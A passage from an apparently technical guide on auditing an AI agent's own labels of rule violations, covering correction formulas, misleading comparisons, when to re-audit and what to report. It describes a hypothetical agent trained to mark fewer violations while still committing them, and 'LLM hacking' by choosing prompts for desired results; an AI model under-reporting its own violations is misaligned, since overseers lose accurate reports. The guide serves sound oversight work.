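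### How much the self-labels add

The average difference narrows the margin only from 4.2 to 3.6 points, although it uses 9,800 more labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels such a combination is worth:

effective labels = *m* / [1 − ρ² × (1 − *m*/*N*)]

Here *m* is the number of human labels, *N* is the total number of items and ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the model's. In the audit, ρ² is 0.29, so 200 human labels combined with the self-labels are as informative as about 278 human labels alone. The next table shows the same calculation for agents that catch more or fewer of the 20 violations.

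| Violations caught | False alarms | ρ² | Effective human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 1 | 0.14 | 232 |
| 8 of 20 | 2 | 0.29 | 278 |
| 18 of 20 | 2 | 0.79 | 886 |

Arawjo's simulations suggest that a model's labels are worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not when it is below 0.2. The ρ² for the company's agent falls between those limits. When estimating a rate, adding the agent's 10,000 labels improves the estimate about as much as adding 78 human labels. If reading a record takes ten minutes, that saves 13 hours, which may justify the correction if the agent's labels already exist but hardly justifies building a system to produce them.

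Bad labels can also widen the margin. If an agent catches 10 of the 20 violations but raises 30 false alarms, adding the average difference gives a margin of 6.0 points, compared with 4.2 from human labels alone. The partial adjustment avoids this by giving poor labels little weight.

### False findings from uncorrected labels

Suppose the company wants to know whether the agent breaks more rules in one project than in another. With enough self-labels, even a small difference will be statistically significant, but it may come from labeling errors. As Camuffo and colleagues point out, errors related to the variable under study can distort a result even when 95% of the labels are right. For example, two projects of equal size might each have violations in 5% of their tasks. If the agent labels all the violations correctly in one project and misses all of them in the other, its labels are right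 on 97.5% of tasks but show violation rates of 5% and zero.

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often this sort of error changes a conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 labeling tasks from 21 social science studies, then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right than another's. The best models' labels led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models' labels for about half. The labels more often hid a real effect than created a false one.

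The 31% partly reflects a strict definition of error. A conclusion counted as wrong if a result was significant with one set of labels, human or model, but not the other, so a tiny change could make a borderline result count as an error. Near the usual threshold of p = 0.05, error rates approached 70%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but better accuracy did not remove the risk, and the risk was no lower on tasks where people agreed well.

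According to the same study, a researcher could produce a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reverse the direction of 68% of the real effects, by choosing among the tested models and a few rewordings of the prompt. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking", by analogy with trying analyses until one gives the desired result. A company that tries several wordings of its label request and keeps the one that yields the fewest violations would be doing the same, perhaps without meaning to.

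Arawjo gives an example in which careful work still leads to a false finding. Arawjo averaged six models' scores for 860 essays, written on four topics by students learning English. The average agreed with human ratings at a weighted κ of 0.66, which many researchers would call substantial. A standard test on the model scores found a small but highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The human ratings of all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had rated essays on one topic slightly too high and those on another slightly too low. After a prediction-powered correction using 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

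In Arawjo's simulations with scores on a five-point scale, false findings were most common when weighted κ was between 0.80 and 0.90. One likely reason is that a judge with little random error makes the test precise enough to detect the judge's own small bias. For yes-or-no labels, a higher κ lowered the risk, but a κ of 0.81 could still come with a false-positive rate of about 37%. Arawjo deliberately built bias into these simulations, and without it the tests had normal false-positive rates. The results show that a correction is still needed when κ is good, though the 37% is not an estimate of how often published studies are wrong.

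Adding more model judges doesn't solve the problem either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

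In tests by Baumann and colleagues, corrections brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10%. The company will therefore often be unable to settle its question with a sound analysis of the labels it has.

### How a comparison can reverse

Suppose the company replaces its agent. The new one breaks fewer rules but reports them more fully.

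| Per 10,000 tasks | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| True violations | 1,074 | 800 |
| Violations marked | 480 | 640 |
| False alarms | 120 | 100 |
| Total marked "rule broken" | 600 (6.0%) | 740 (7.4%) |

The count rises by nearly a quarter even though violations have fallen by a quarter. Correcting both counts with the old agent's error rates makes the mistake larger. The 1978 formula then gives 12.6% for the old agent and 16.2% for the new one, whose true rate is 8%.

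Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of reversal in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Applying the 1978 formula with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better with Qwen's. With separate error rates for each model, the same formula gave an interval more than 100 points wide. Prediction-powered corrections, also made separately for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14 to 15 points.

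Fiedler recommends reporting *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, for each model. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. For Mistral Large, *J* was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, a clear sign that comparing the two models' scores could be unfair. But the comparison can be unfair even when the values are similar. On math questions, the gap in *J* was small enough to be due to chance, and Gemma and Qwen were almost equally accurate, yet the raw scores and the shared correction both still showed Gemma significantly behind.

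So each agent needs its own audit. Two audits of 200 tasks, each with a margin of 3.6 points, would measure the difference between agents to within about 5 points, which is too imprecise to detect a fall from 10.7% to 8%. Measuring the difference to within 2.5 points would require about 830 audited tasks per agent, if the new agent's labels are about as informative as the old one's. Giving both agents the same tasks should reduce that number, because differences in task difficulty would largely cancel out.

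### When to repeat the check

An audit applies to one agent, using one labeling procedure on one mix of tasks. If any of these changes, the change determines which parts of the audit the company can reuse.

| Change | Still usable | Needs a new check |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model, or new instructions for the work | Codebook and test cases | A fresh audit, because the old human labels describe other work |
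| New wording of the label request, shown only after the work is done | Audited records and their human labels | The agent's labels on those records |
| New definition in the codebook | Audited records | Both sets of labels for the affected categories |
| New mix of tasks | Audited tasks of the kinds that remain, with new weights | A sample of the new kinds |
| Labels now affect training | Codebook | A fresh audit that the training process never sees |

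The change in the second row requires the least work to check. If the company changes only how it asks for the label, the agent can relabel the 200 records and the company can compare the results with the human labels it already has. The same applies when the company replaces an outside model coder, since the new coder may err in a different direction from the old one. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a set of human-rights tests for language models, three of the model judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged them, in one case by 14 to 1, while another wrongly flagged more than it missed. One judge's safety filter also made it refuse a disproportionate share of the cases that contained violations, so dropping refusals would have lowered the apparent violation rate.

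A new mix of tasks can cause errors that did not appear in the original audit. Mohl and colleagues developed their scanners on records with no back-and-forth between an agent and a user. When they tested the scanners on customer-service conversations, GPT-5.4 treated customers' ordinary remarks as leaked answers. In one case, it gave the highest severity score because a customer had said which order contained a tablet.

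Even if the error rates stay the same, the share of marks that are correct depends on how common violations are. At the audit's error rates, 80% of marks are correct when 10% of tasks contain a violation. If only 2% of new tasks contain one, just 42% of marks will be correct, because there are fewer violations to catch and more clean tasks to mark by mistake. A reviewer might conclude that the agent had become careless about labeling when only the tasks had changed.

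Training is the most serious change because it can change the labels without changing the agent's behavior. Suppose the company rewards its agent for tasks labeled "no rule broken", and the share of marked tasks falls from 6% to 2%. Correcting the 2% with the old audit difference would give 7%, and correcting it with the old error rates would give 2.3%. Both estimates suggest fewer violations, but the true rate could still be 10.7% if the agent has simply learned to mark fewer of them. An audit after training would reveal this, provided the audited tasks were not used in training. The same can happen when the reward is indirect, for instance if engineers keep whichever version of the agent reports the fewest violations.

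The company may not hear about every change, so it should also audit a small random sample on a fixed schedule. Auditing fifty tasks a month gives a margin of error of about 7 points, which is small enough to detect a sharp drop in the labels' accuracy but not a gradual decline. Combining four months of samples reduces the margin to 3.6 points, the same as in the original audit, provided nothing important changed during those months.

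Coders should not use these tasks to improve the label request. Arawjo warns that even informally adjusting the request after reading the disagreements makes the labels look better on those items than on others.

### What to record and publish

Arawjo and Fiedler both offer reporting checklists. Besides the table of counts for each agent, a report on self-labels should include these items.

| Item | In the company's case |
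|---|---|
| Raw count | 600 of 10,000 tasks marked "rule broken" |
| Versions | Agent, label request, codebook, and the dates of the tasks |
| How the audit tasks were chosen | 200 at random; for a stratified audit, the size of each stratum and the number checked |
| Corrected rate, method and margin | 11.0% ± 3.6 points, by the average audit difference |
| Rate from human labels alone | 10.0% ± 4.2 points |
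| Other versions tried | Every label request or model tested, including those with less welcome results |
| Use in training or selection | Whether the labels affected which agent the company trained or kept |
| Next check | A date, and the changes that would bring it forward |

The company should choose the correction before it sees the results. Otherwise it could pick whichever figure from 10.0% to 12.6% suits its purpose. It should also keep the audited records themselves, so it can recode them when a definition changes.

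### Decision rules for the three uses

**Choosing tasks for review.** The self-labels are useful despite their low sensitivity, because a marked task is about 13 times as likely to contain a violation as an unmarked one (80% against 6.3%). Reviewers should start with the marked tasks but should not treat the unmarked ones as cleared. Before the audit, the company should decide how many missed violations it can accept. If the upper limit for the unmarked tasks is above that number, the company needs another way of finding suspicious tasks, such as a program or a different model.

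**Estimating a rate.** If the company publishes the 6%, it should put a corrected figure beside it. If ρ² is below about 0.2, it should use the human labels alone. If the margin is too wide for the decision, adding human labels will narrow it more than adding self-labels.

To compare two agents, the company should audit each one separately and report a difference only if the interval for that difference excludes zero. If it can do only one audit, it can publish the two raw counts as counts of labels, but it shouldn't say that either agent behaves better. The same rules apply to comparing a single agent before and after training.
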